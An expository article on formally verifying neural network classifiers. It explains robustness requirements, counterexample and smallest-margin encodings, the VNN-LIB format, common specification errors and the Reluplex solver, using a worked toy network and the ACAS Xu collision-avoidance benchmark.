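# Formal verification of neural network classifiers by satisfiability and optimisation encodings

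## Classifiers, requirements and verdicts

Formal verification of a neural network classifier means trying to prove that the classifier gives one required answer on every input in a specified set, or finding an input in the set where it does not. The set is usually infinite, so the classifier cannot be run on every member. Satisfiability and optimisation encodings instead express the trained network as mathematical constraints for a solver, with the weights as constants and the input as a variable. With a satisfiability encoding, the solver searches for any input that violates the requirement. With an optimisation encoding, it searches for the input that minimises the margin between the required answer's score and the highest competing score.

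The earliest attempts managed only tiny networks. The oldest of the 39 works collected in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) was published by Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. They replaced the smooth curves inside a network with straight pieces, passed the result to an existing constraint solver, and refined the pieces whenever the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this approach handled networks with up to 20 hidden nodes. In 2016 Bastani and colleagues turned the search into a linear program, which is much easier to solve, but only by shrinking the input set until no node could switch between its on and off states. Several purpose-built solvers followed in 2017, including Ehlers's Planet and Reluplex. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties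 of networks with 300 hidden nodes.

### From input to prediction

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction, without loops. Each layer takes the list of values from the layer before it, multiplies that list by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and there a further step follows: an activation function acts on each value separately. The networks that matter here use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. In symbols, hidden layer i computes

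v_i = ReLU(W_i v_(i−1) + b_i),

where W_i holds the weights and b_i the biases. The output layer normally leaves the ReLU out, so that its values can be negative.

A network with ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region every ReLU stays either on or off, so the network behaves there like a single linear function. The number of regions makes verification hard. Without the ReLUs, all the layers together would reduce to one linear function, which would be easy to verify.

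A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons and three classes called A, B and C:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- A = 2.5, B = h1 + h2 and C = h1 − h2

All the biases are zero except A's, which is 2.5. The weights leading into A are also zero, so its score is always 2.5. At the input (1, 0.5), z1 is 1.5 and z2 is 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the scores are A = 2.5, B = 2 and C = 1.

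These raw scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction, so this input goes to A. Many classifiers apply one more function, softmax, to turn the logits into probabilities. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives it as

softmax_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + ... + exp(f_n)),

where f_i is the logit of class i and n is the number of classes. Logits of 2.5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 55, 33 and 12 percent. The order has not changed, and it never can: every class has the same positive denominator, and the exponential function always gives a larger result for a larger input. If the requirement concerns only which class comes first, a verifier can drop softmax and compare logits. This is a real saving, because exponentials are not piecewise linear and would spoil the structure that the solvers exploit. A requirement on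 the probability itself (say, at least 90 percent for class A) would bring the exponentials back in.

### The requirement and the input set

Write X for the input set, c for the required class and f_j(x) for the logit of class j at input x. The requirement is then:

for every x in X and every rival j, f_c(x) > f_j(x).

In the small example, X is the set of points (x1, x2) with both coordinates in [−1, 1], the required class is A, and the rivals are B and C.

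The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a failure. Albarghouthi instead assumes that ties do not occur, while Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, ask only that the required class reach the maximum, so a tie passes. The choice rarely matters in practice, but a solver needs one rule or the other.

Most published work takes X to be a small neighbourhood of one known input. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every x' that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. These inputs form a box centred on x. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, and the box contains every image whose pixels all lie within 0.1 of the original's. Local robustness in this sense does not require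 the label to be correct. A network that misclassifies the original 7 as a 1 is still locally robust if it labels every image in the box as a 1. To require the correct label as well, one has to set c to the true label.

The box can also come from perturbations other than uniform changes to an image. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, verified two small networks that classify faults in the reaction wheels that turn a satellite. Their property has the same general form, with a lower and an upper bound for each input and one target class. The raw data, however, are time series, and the engineers they consulted cared about sensor noise, slow drift, missing readings and changes of amplitude. An analytical step also processes the measurements before they reach the networks. The researchers could not verify the whole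 algorithm, so the proofs cover only the networks.

An input set can also describe a kind of situation, with no central example. The standard case is ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original design looks up a score for each advisory in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) reported in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table still took over 2 GB after heavy downsampling, too much for certified avionics. They trained a neural network to approximate it in about a thousandth of the space. A later version uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.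 Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds.

These 45 networks are a research prototype, but they have become the field's common test case. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes them as an alternative to the lookup tables and notes that they have not been proven to always prevent a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the networks were still a benchmark at this yearly competition, with 186 problems.

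One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked requires a "strong right" advisory whenever an intruder is close by and coming in from the left. As an input set this becomes a five-dimensional box:

| Input | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 250 to 400 feet |
| Direction of intruder, counter-clockwise from own heading | 0.2 to 0.4 radians |
| Intruder's heading relative to own heading | −3.141592 to −3.136592 radians (almost exactly opposite) |
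| Own speed | 100 to 400 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 400 feet per second |

Papers differ on whether the best advisory has the lowest or the highest score. In the networks that Katz and colleagues verified, it has the lowest, so the requirement is f_c(x) < f_j(x) for every rival j. Julian and colleagues pick the advisory with the highest score. Multiplying the weights and biases of the output layer by −1 reverses the order of the scores, so the highest-score rule also applies to the networks of Katz and colleagues.

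The basic requirement is that one class beats all its rivals over a single box of inputs, but some ACAS Xu properties take other forms. One requires that "clear of conflict" not win when the intruder is straight ahead and closing, which holds if, at each input, at least one rival beats it. Another covers two separate boxes, one for intruders to the left and one for intruders to the right. Verifiers can handle such variants.

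### Why testing can refute but not prove

A counterexample is an input in X at which some rival scores at least as high as the required class. One counterexample is enough to refute the requirement, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. Checking individual inputs does not prove that the requirement holds. In the small example, A wins at (1, 0.5), at (0, 0), where B and C are both 0, and at (−0.5, 1), where z2 is negative, its ReLU outputs zero, and B and C are both 0.5. These are three points out of infinitely many, and a counterexample could in principle lie anywhere between them.

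Running more tests does not change this. Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to show that the networks contained no faulty behaviour. With 256 grey levels per pixel, the number of possible digital images is finite, but the box around the handwritten 7 still contains more than 10^1,100 of them, which is too many to test.

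Adversarial attacks find counterexamples far more efficiently than random sampling does. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere in X and moves the input step by step in the direction that most helps a rival class, pulling it back whenever it leaves X. If an attack finds nothing, either no counterexample exists or the search got stuck before reaching one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark called SoundnessBench in which every problem has a counterexample, and some were deliberately made hard for standard attacks to find. For another benchmark in the competition, built on image classifiers, the proposers ran projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on each image. They kept only images for which it found no counterexample and a quick proof method also failed.

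### Holds, violated, unknown

A verifier takes a network and a requirement, normally with a time limit, and returns one of three outcomes. *Holds* means that it has proved the requirement for all of X. *Violated* means that it has found a counterexample, which it should return. *Unknown* covers everything else, including running out of time. Katz and colleagues got all three outcomes on ACAS Xu. The "strong right" property held. A property limiting the advisories that may follow a "weak left" was violated, and the counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that was already suspected from simulations. The solver timed out on a third property, that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

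A verifier is *sound* if it reports "holds" only when the requirement holds, and "violated" only when it has a real counterexample. It is *complete* if it always reaches one of those two verdicts when given enough time. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but incomplete, and useless. Szász and colleagues describe the opposite failure, an attack that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample. It counts as complete because it never rejects a true requirement, but it is not sound because it also approves every false requirement whose counterexample it missed.

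The literature does not use "soundness" and "completeness" uniformly. Szász and colleagues define both by the "true" answer alone, so soundness means that every "true" answer is correct and completeness means that every true requirement is proved. Meng and colleagues use only two outcomes, safe and unsafe, so a sound verifier in their sense may call a safe network unsafe because the proof failed. With three outcomes, that case belongs under "unknown". Under the two-outcome convention, a report that a sound tool found a network "unsafe" may therefore mean only that the tool failed to prove it safe.

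Meng and colleagues observe that in practice a verifier usually has to give up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time. The early solvers were sound and complete, but some runs would not finish. Many later methods gave up completeness instead. They quickly compute bounds that are certain to enclose the network's true scores. But as *FAME* (2026) explains, the bounds may be too loose to prove a requirement that is true, and the verifier then returns "unknown". On very small networks, a verifier can have all three properties. Marabou, the solver that Longuet and colleagues used, could settle every query about the satellite networks, each of which has one hidden layer of 10 neurons.

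Nobody designs a verifier to be unsound on purpose, because a proof that might be wrong has little value. The scoring at VNN-COMP reflects this. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Even a sound verdict normally applies to the network as a function on the real numbers. The program that runs on a chip rounds its results at almost every step, and Szász and colleagues argue that it is a different mathematical object, for which the proof may fail.

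## Two ways to state the requirement: a counterexample query and a smallest margin

Both encodings start from the requirement, written as a single sentence:

for every x in X and every rival j, f_c(x) > f_j(x).

### Negating the requirement

The negation takes three steps.

1. If the sentence is false, it fails at some particular input, so "for every x in X" becomes "there is an x in X".
2. At that input the required class fails against some particular rival, so "every rival j" becomes "there is a rival j".
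3. Failing to score strictly higher means scoring the same or lower, so f_c(x) > f_j(x) becomes f_j(x) ≥ f_c(x).

Negating the requirement gives the condition that f_j(x) ≥ f_c(x) for some x in X and some rival class j. The input x must still lie in X. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the general pattern, in which a condition P on the input implies a condition Q on the output. A counterexample satisfies P and violates Q, so negating P as well would move the search outside the input set.

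A classifier has finitely many classes, so "there is a rival" is an OR over a list. For the small network the formula is

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 AND −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 AND (B ≥ A OR C ≥ A),

together with the equations that produce A, B and C from x1 and x2. This is the counterexample query, a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample exists. SAT means that the requirement is violated and UNSAT that it holds, which is easy to get backwards.

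The requirement uses AND (A must exceed both B and C), but the counterexample query must use OR, "B ≥ A OR C ≥ A", because either condition alone violates the requirement. Suppose that A is only 1.5 and that x2 ranges over [−1, 0] instead of [−1, 1]. At (1, 0) both hidden neurons output 1, so B is 2 and C is 0. This point is a counterexample because B exceeds A. But C never rises above 0 on this input set, because x2 ≤ 0 makes h1 no larger than h2. The formula "B ≥ A AND C ≥ A" is therefore UNSAT, and the verifier would wrongly report that the requirement holds. Testing on the full square would not reveal this mistake, because B and C both reach 2 at (1, 1), which makes both the faulty query and the correct one SAT.

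Some requirements need a counterexample query that joins its comparisons with AND. If ACAS Xu must not choose "clear of conflict", a counterexample is an input where that advisory scores at least as well as each of the other four.

### One query or several

A verifier can check the rival classes one at a time, because some input satisfies "B ≥ A or C ≥ A" exactly when some input satisfies B ≥ A or some input satisfies C ≥ A. K classes therefore give K − 1 separate queries. The requirement holds if every query returns UNSAT, and a single SAT result refutes it. The satellite networks that Longuet and colleagues checked have four classes each (no fault and three levels of urgency), so each requirement became three Marabou queries, each with 13 constraints over 60 variables.

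According to the documentation of Vehicle, a tool that generates solver queries from readable specifications, query formats often lack disjunction, so one property has to be split into many queries. The solver then repeats work, because every query contains the same input set and hidden layers. With 100 classes, it has to process both 99 times.

But the separate answers show which rival class can win. On a satellite, for example, mistaking one level of urgency for another does less harm than missing a fault. When Longuet and colleagues counted only confusions between fault and no fault, the robustness rates rose for every kind of perturbation. This requirement is weaker, so the proofs don't rule out confusions between levels of urgency.

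A query with AND cannot be split this way, because the two SAT answers may come from different inputs, neither of which satisfies both conditions.

### The query as a file

Most verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB, which the yearly competition adopted in its second edition. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe the first version. It borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the language of general-purpose logic solvers, and leaves the network, including its weights, in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, defend this separation, arguing that it lets the verifier work on the same file that engineers deploy.

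In version 2.0, after an opening line with the version number, the query for the small network reads:

```
(declare-network example
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x1, and Y[0], Y[1] and Y[2] are A, B and C. Operators come before their arguments. An implicit AND joins the assertions, and the last line contains the OR over the rivals. Under the competition rules set out by Ladner and colleagues, a specification file defines the counterexamples, and a requirement that covers several boxes can also put an OR on the input side.

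Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no declarations, so a solver recognised inputs and outputs by the letters X and Y. It also had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools came to accept slightly different dialects. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the replacement in December 2025, and the 2026 competition was the first to use it.

The new version has types, and a formal grammar and semantics that define exactly what a file means mathematically. The type "real" in the query above lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the deployed program rounds. Replacing it with "float32" would make the query about 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A file can now also describe networks with several inputs and outputs, constrain hidden layers, and refer to several networks at once. It can declare that two networks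 are identical or share a structure, so that a solver can reuse its bounds.

The grammar and the types matter most for a single classifier on a box. References to several networks are for other requirements, such as that a compressed network agrees with its original. Adoption was quick but partial. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a 2.0 version, and Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of these files and fell back on 1.0 for unknown constructs.

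### The smallest margin

The optimisation form keeps the size of the win. The margin against rival j at input x is

m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

and the smallest margin m* is the minimum of m_j(x) over all x in X and all rivals j. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, a paper on making such minimisation problems smaller, start from this form.

In the small network, C never exceeds B, because h2 is never negative, so only B matters. If both hidden neurons are on, B = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is on, B is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, again at most 2. If both are off, B is 0. The largest value of B is therefore 2, and the smallest margin is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The margin is 0.5 at every point of the edge x1 = 1.

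If X is non-empty, closed (it includes its boundary) and bounded, the requirement holds exactly when m* > 0.

Suppose first that m* > 0. Every margin at every input is at least m*, so every margin is positive and the required class always has the highest score.

Now suppose the requirement holds, and let m(x) be the smallest of the margins at x. Each logit is a continuous function of the input, because the network is a composition of linear maps and ReLUs, which are continuous. The minimum of finitely many continuous functions is also continuous, so m is continuous. Since X is non-empty, closed and bounded, the extreme value theorem implies that m attains its minimum over X at some point x* in X, so m* = m(x*). The required class wins everywhere in X, including at x*, so m* > 0.

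X must be closed for the extreme value theorem to guarantee that some input attains the smallest margin. Suppose A is 2 and X is the square without its right-hand edge, so that x1 < 1. B is then below 2 at every point of X, so the requirement holds. But the margin gets arbitrarily close to 0 near the missing edge, so its greatest lower bound is 0 and no input attains it. Boundedness rules out a similar case, in which the margin shrinks towards 0 as the inputs go to infinity. An ordinary box has finite limits and includes its edges, so the equivalence applies to it.

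### Ties

With A = 2 on the full square, the smallest margin is 0. A and B tie along the edge x1 = 1, so every point on that edge is a counterexample under the strict requirement. With A = 1.5, the point (1, 0) is a counterexample even if ties are allowed, because B is 2 there and the margin is −0.5.

To allow ties, one can require only f_c(x) ≥ f_j(x). The negation is then the strict inequality f_j(x) > f_c(x). The version 2.0 grammar includes strict comparisons, but many solvers cannot process them. These solvers use linear programming, which works with closed regions. A minimum may not exist over a region without its boundary, as in the example with the missing edge. A solver that treats > as ≥ would return a point on the edge x1 = 1 and wrongly report a violation.

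A common workaround is to search for f_j(x) ≥ f_c(x) + ε, where ε is a small positive number. This excludes ties, but it also misses real violations smaller than ε. If A were 1.9999 and ε were 0.001, the query would be UNSAT although B exceeds A along the edge. The margin form avoids this problem in principle, because a lower bound of exactly 0 proves a requirement that permits ties.

Published definitions sometimes treat ties inconsistently. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) defines robustness so that a tie passes, but its constraints for a counterexample also accept a tie. Several of the paper's encodings stopped as soon as they found a solution at the border, with value 0, and some of these solutions were not valid counterexamples because large constants in the encoding had magnified small numerical errors. Of four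 variants built on mixed-integer programming, only the one that kept minimising until the value was negative solved all 500 problems in one test set.

### Which evidence gives which verdict

A verifier rarely needs the exact minimum. If it can show that the smallest margin is at least 0.1, the requirement holds. The margin at any input in X is an upper bound on the smallest margin, and an input whose margin is 0 or less is a counterexample.

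| Verdict | From counterexample queries | From the smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | UNSAT for every rival | A proved lower bound above 0 |
| Violated | SAT for at least one rival, with a real input | An input in X with margin 0 or less |
| Unknown | No SAT, and at least one rival undecided | No such input, and no lower bound above 0 |

A lower bound of −1 for the small network would leave the verdict at "unknown", because that bound holds for this network, whose smallest margin is 0.5, but can also hold for a network with a counterexample. The input in the "violated" row must also give a margin of 0 or less when the network itself runs on it, because many solvers work with a relaxation, whose minimum can lie at values that the network never produces.

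Neither a timeout nor a failed search by sampling shows whether the requirement holds. NNV, a verifier described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, first runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it must compute an enclosure of all the network's possible outputs before it can report "holds".

A counterexample query that times out gives no answer, whereas an interrupted minimisation may still give lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin, say −0.2 and 0.5. The margin also roughly indicates how hard a property is to decide. Bunel and colleagues trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones and asked whether one score could exceed the other by a chosen constant. They varied the constant to control by how much the property held or failed. Properties with margins near 0 took much longer to decide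 than those with large positive or negative margins.

### Bounding the difference, not the logits

Bounding each logit separately and comparing the bounds can fail to prove a requirement that holds. Suppose a single input x lies in [0, 10], and the logits are f_c(x) = x + 1 for the required class and f_j(x) = x for a rival. The required class's logit is always exactly 1 higher. But it ranges over [1, 11] and the rival's over [0, 10], so subtracting the rival's maximum from the required class's minimum gives 1 − 10 = −9, which does not prove that the required class wins.

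The separate bounds are exact, so a better solver would not help. The loss of precision comes from combining the minimum at x = 0 with the maximum at x = 10, as if the network could receive both inputs at once. Subtracting first cancels x and gives a bound of 1.

A verifier therefore does the subtraction inside the network. Xu and colleagues append a linear layer with one output for each rival class. Each output has weight +1 for the required class, −1 for that rival and 0 for the rest, so it equals the margin over that rival, which the solver bounds directly.

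### Converting one form into the other

One can answer the query with an optimiser by minimising the margin and checking the sign of the minimum. The optimiser can stop before it reaches the exact minimum if it finds a margin of 0 or less or proves a lower bound above 0.

The reverse conversion uses a threshold t. Lowering the required class's bias by t lowers every margin by t, so the query for the altered network is SAT exactly when m* ≤ t. (The small network with A = 2 is the original with t = 0.5.) Bisection then closes in on the minimum. For A = 2.5 the unaltered query is UNSAT, so m* > 0, and the margin at (0, 0) is 2.5, so m* ≤ 2.5. The next queries go as follows:

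| t | Answer | Smallest margin lies in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | SAT | (0, 1.25] |
| 0.625 | SAT | (0, 0.625] |
| 0.3125 | UNSAT | (0.3125, 0.625] |
| 0.46875 | UNSAT | (0.46875, 0.625] |

Each query halves the interval, and 12 queries bring its width below 0.001. The search can go faster because a SAT answer comes with an input. If the first such input is (1, 0), the upper bound drops to 0.5 immediately.

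Several rivals can also share one query, even if the solver does not support OR. The minimum of two margins a and b is

min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).

If b is larger than a, the ReLU outputs the excess, and subtracting it from b leaves a. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0, which leaves b. Since this formula uses only operations that the network already contains, the verifier can add it to the network as extra layers. In the small network, a = A − B and b = A − C, so b − a = B − C = 2·h2. This is never negative, so the new ReLU always passes its input unchanged, and the result is A − B, the smaller of the two.

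K classes need K − 2 such steps. Bunel and colleagues use this kind of construction to reduce any combination of AND and OR over linear conditions to the sign of a single output. In a network where every value has to pass through a ReLU on its way to the next layer, b may be negative, and the ReLU would set it to zero. They therefore use a known lower bound to shift such a value up before the ReLU, and shift it back afterwards. Agate, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, similarly turns the network and its specification into one combined model.

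Merging does not make the problem easier, as Bunel and colleagues acknowledge. It replaces K − 1 runs on smaller networks with one run on a larger network, since each merging step adds a ReLU that may be unstable. Which approach takes less computation depends on how many rival classes could plausibly get the highest score.

A further variant changes what the solver minimises. Instead of fixing a box around an input x0 and minimising the margin, one can look for the misclassified input closest to x0. With distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the problem is:

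minimise d, subject to |x_i − x0_i| ≤ d for every coordinate i, and f_j(x) ≥ f_c(x) for some rival j.

For the small network with A = 2.5 and x0 = (0, 0), B can reach at most 2d within distance d. It first ties with A at d = 1.25, which is outside the original square, so the network is locally robust at (0, 0) for every δ below 1.25. Solving for this smallest distance once answers the question for all box sizes, but the solver must consider a larger region, where more neurons are unstable. Bisection on δ with ordinary queries leads to the same number. The 500 problems that Bunel and colleagues used in the test above come from such a search, on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Some are extremely close to the border between SAT and UNSAT.

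### Specification errors

A solver proves a fact about the query in the file. If that query does not express the intended requirement, even a correct proof does not show that the network meets the requirement.

Suppose someone swaps the bounds on x1, so that the constraints become x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ −1. No input satisfies both, so the query is UNSAT and the verifier reports "holds" for any network and any required class. A simple check is to delete the assertion about the outputs and confirm that the rest is SAT. One can also repeat the query with a different required class. Two classes cannot both have the highest score at every point of a non-empty set, so if both queries are UNSAT, either the input set is empty or the solver is faulty. The input set can also be far smaller than intended. The sample with which Roy and colleagues illustrate version 1.0 sets both bounds of every input to 0,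 which is harmless in an illustration, but a proof with those bounds would cover only a single point.

A wrong class index can be just as damaging. Take A = 1.5 and x2 in [−1, 0] again, and suppose that the last line of the file compares A with C twice and never with B. The query is then UNSAT, even though B wins at (1, 0). A related mistake is easy to make with the ACAS Xu networks, because their lowest score wins. If the query assumes that the highest score wins, an UNSAT answer would prove that the required advisory always comes last.

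A specification can also state either the requirement or its negation. Demarchi and colleagues' example for version 1.0 concerns a network that controls a car's acceleration, and its formula describes the safe outputs. Under the competition's convention, the same formula would define the counterexamples. SAT would then mean only that some input leads to a safe output, and UNSAT, which a tool reports as "holds", would mean that every output is unsafe. A solver cannot detect this mismatch, nor can it detect the example's other error: the formula limits the acceleration to between −3 and 1, while the explanation below it gives the range as −1 to 3.

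Scaling errors arise because engineers think in physical units and networks usually take normalised inputs. For an image network that expects grey levels from 0 to 255, a box of ±0.1 around a picture contains no other digital picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same ±0.1 allows changes of up to 25 grey levels per pixel. For ACAS Xu, somebody has to convert the bounds from feet and radians to the networks' input scale before a solver can use them.

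Automating this step removes one source of error but can add another. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes software that takes the normalisation from the user's specification and produces a network file that normalises its own inputs. With the verifier PyRAT, the verdicts on all the ACAS Xu properties stayed the same, but the Python interface to Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none. The investigation found an inconsistency between the interface and the underlying solver.

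In some applications, nobody can write down the right input set. Longuet and colleagues wanted to cover every input that sensor noise could produce after the processing step, but could not compute that set. Instead, they perturbed each recording ten times, processed the results, and took the smallest box that contained them. Using 100 perturbations widened the box by only about 2 percent and took roughly nine times as much computation. The box may still miss inputs that real noise would produce, or include some that it could not. A result of "holds" therefore proves the requirement only for the box, and its relevance to the satellite depends on the experiments that suggested the box was a good approximation.

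## Answering the query with satisfiability solvers

Nearly everything in a counterexample query is linear: the box of inputs, the weighted sums inside the network, and the comparison between two logits. Solvers handle large systems of linear constraints well. The ReLUs are the exception, but each of them consists of two linear pieces, so one can write it as a choice:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

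Both options apply at z = 0, where they give the same output, h = 0. Choosing one option for every neuron turns the query into a system of linear constraints. The query is SAT if at least one combination of choices gives a system with a solution, and UNSAT if none does.

The small network has two ReLUs and therefore four combinations. Class B reaches A's score of 2.5 only if h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5, and each combination turns this into a different demand on the inputs:

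| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | The query demands | Why no input in the square meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 | x1 would have to be 1.25, and it is at most 1 |
| On | Off | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 | The sum is at most 2 |
| Off | On | x1 − x2 ≥ 2.5 | The difference is at most 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 ≥ 2.5 | False for every input |

All four fail, so the query is UNSAT. Class C needs no check of its own, because its score never exceeds B's.

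Listing cases like this works for two neurons, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so about 10^90 combinations. A usable solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

### A Boolean search with a linear solver behind it

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the standard technique for formulas that mix logical choices with arithmetic. A SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, searches through the choices. A theory solver, here one for linear constraints, checks whether any real numbers are consistent with those choices.

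A SAT solver looks for an assignment of Boolean variables that makes every clause true, where a clause is an OR of variables or their negations. The solver sets one variable, then finds clauses that can now be satisfied in only one way and sets their remaining variables accordingly, a step called unit propagation. If a clause becomes false, the solver backtracks. This procedure dates from 1961 and is called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. Combined with a theory solver, it is called DPLL(T).

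Albarghouthi sets out the simplest version of the loop. In the small network, let v1 mean that neuron 1 is on and v2 that neuron 2 is on. At first no clause restricts them, so the SAT solver may propose that both are true. The theory solver finds that the matching linear constraints have no solution, so the loop blocks this combination by adding the clause "not v1 or not v2". The other three combinations also fail, and the loop adds a clause for each. The four clauses contradict one another, so the answer is UNSAT.

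This loop still visits every combination. General-purpose SMT solvers are far more refined, but they did badly on networks. Katz and colleagues tried four of them on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours. Yices and MathSAT each answered two, while CVC4 and Z3 answered none. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three within a second each and timed out on the other five, apparently whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison does not test how well the solvers prove that no solution exists. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to slow exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs.

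### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, which Dantzig developed in 1947 for linear problems. Simplex keeps a table of equations, the tableau, in which each variable on the left is a weighted sum of variables on the right. It also stores a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations but may break the bounds, and the algorithm repairs one broken bound at a time. It can change a right-hand variable directly and recalculate the left-hand variables. To change a left-hand variable, it first performs a pivot, which solves that variable's equation for one of the variables on the right so that the two swap places.

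Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm extends simplex to handle ReLUs. It stores each neuron's input z and output h as separate variables and lets h differ temporarily from ReLU(z), just as simplex lets a variable temporarily violate its bounds. It then repairs violated ReLU constraints in the same way as violated bounds.

To give the algorithm something to find, lower A to 1.5 in the small network. The tableau is

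- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- s = h1 + h2

where x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], h1 and h2 are at least 0, and s must be at least 1.5. All values start at 0. Reluplex could then proceed as follows, repairing bounds before ReLUs:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | s | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s is below 1.5 |
| Raise s by way of h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h1 does not match z1 |
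| Raise z1 by way of x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1, and h2 does not match z2 |
| Lower x1 by way of x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | h2 does not match z2 |
| Raise h2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | h1 does not match z1 |
| Raise h1 by way of s | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Nothing |

The solver returns SAT with the counterexample (1, 0.5), where B scores 2 and A scores 1.5. It found this without branching on whether any neuron was on or off.

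Proving UNSAT depends more on bound tightening, in which the algorithm derives new bounds from the equations. With A set back to 2.5, h1 + h2 must reach 2.5. Since x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], z1 and z2 are at most 2, and so are h1 and h2. Each of h1 and h2 must therefore be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is on, so h1 = z1 and h2 = z2. Then h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2 and cannot reach 2.5, so the algorithm has ruled out all four cases without splitting.

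Bound tightening takes time, and ordinary simplex programs use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found it worth the time, because each ReLU it fixes halves the number of remaining combinations. After they split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, tightening often fixed all the others.

Repairs can cycle, with each one breaking a ReLU that another has just fixed, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU. As a last resort, when the count reaches five, it splits the problem into a branch with z ≥ 0 and a branch with z ≤ 0. If the bounds in a branch contradict each other, it backtracks, sometimes by several splits at once. For example, if Reluplex finds a contradiction after eight nested splits but the contradiction already follows from the first five, it undoes the last three together.

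### Why it stops and why its answers are right

Simplex can cycle, but Bland's rule prevents this by putting the variables in a fixed order and always picking the first eligible one. The algorithm then never returns to an earlier arrangement of the tableau, so it repairs the bounds in finitely many steps. The solver repairs each ReLU at most a fixed number of times before splitting on it, and the split settles that ReLU for the rest of the branch. With n ReLUs, a branch contains at most n splits, so the whole search is finite. Once a branch has split on every ReLU, simplex alone decides the remaining linear problem.

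A SAT answer is correct because Reluplex returns it only when the current values satisfy every equation, bound and ReLU constraint. Pivots only rearrange the equations, and bounds only get tighter, so these values also solve the original query.

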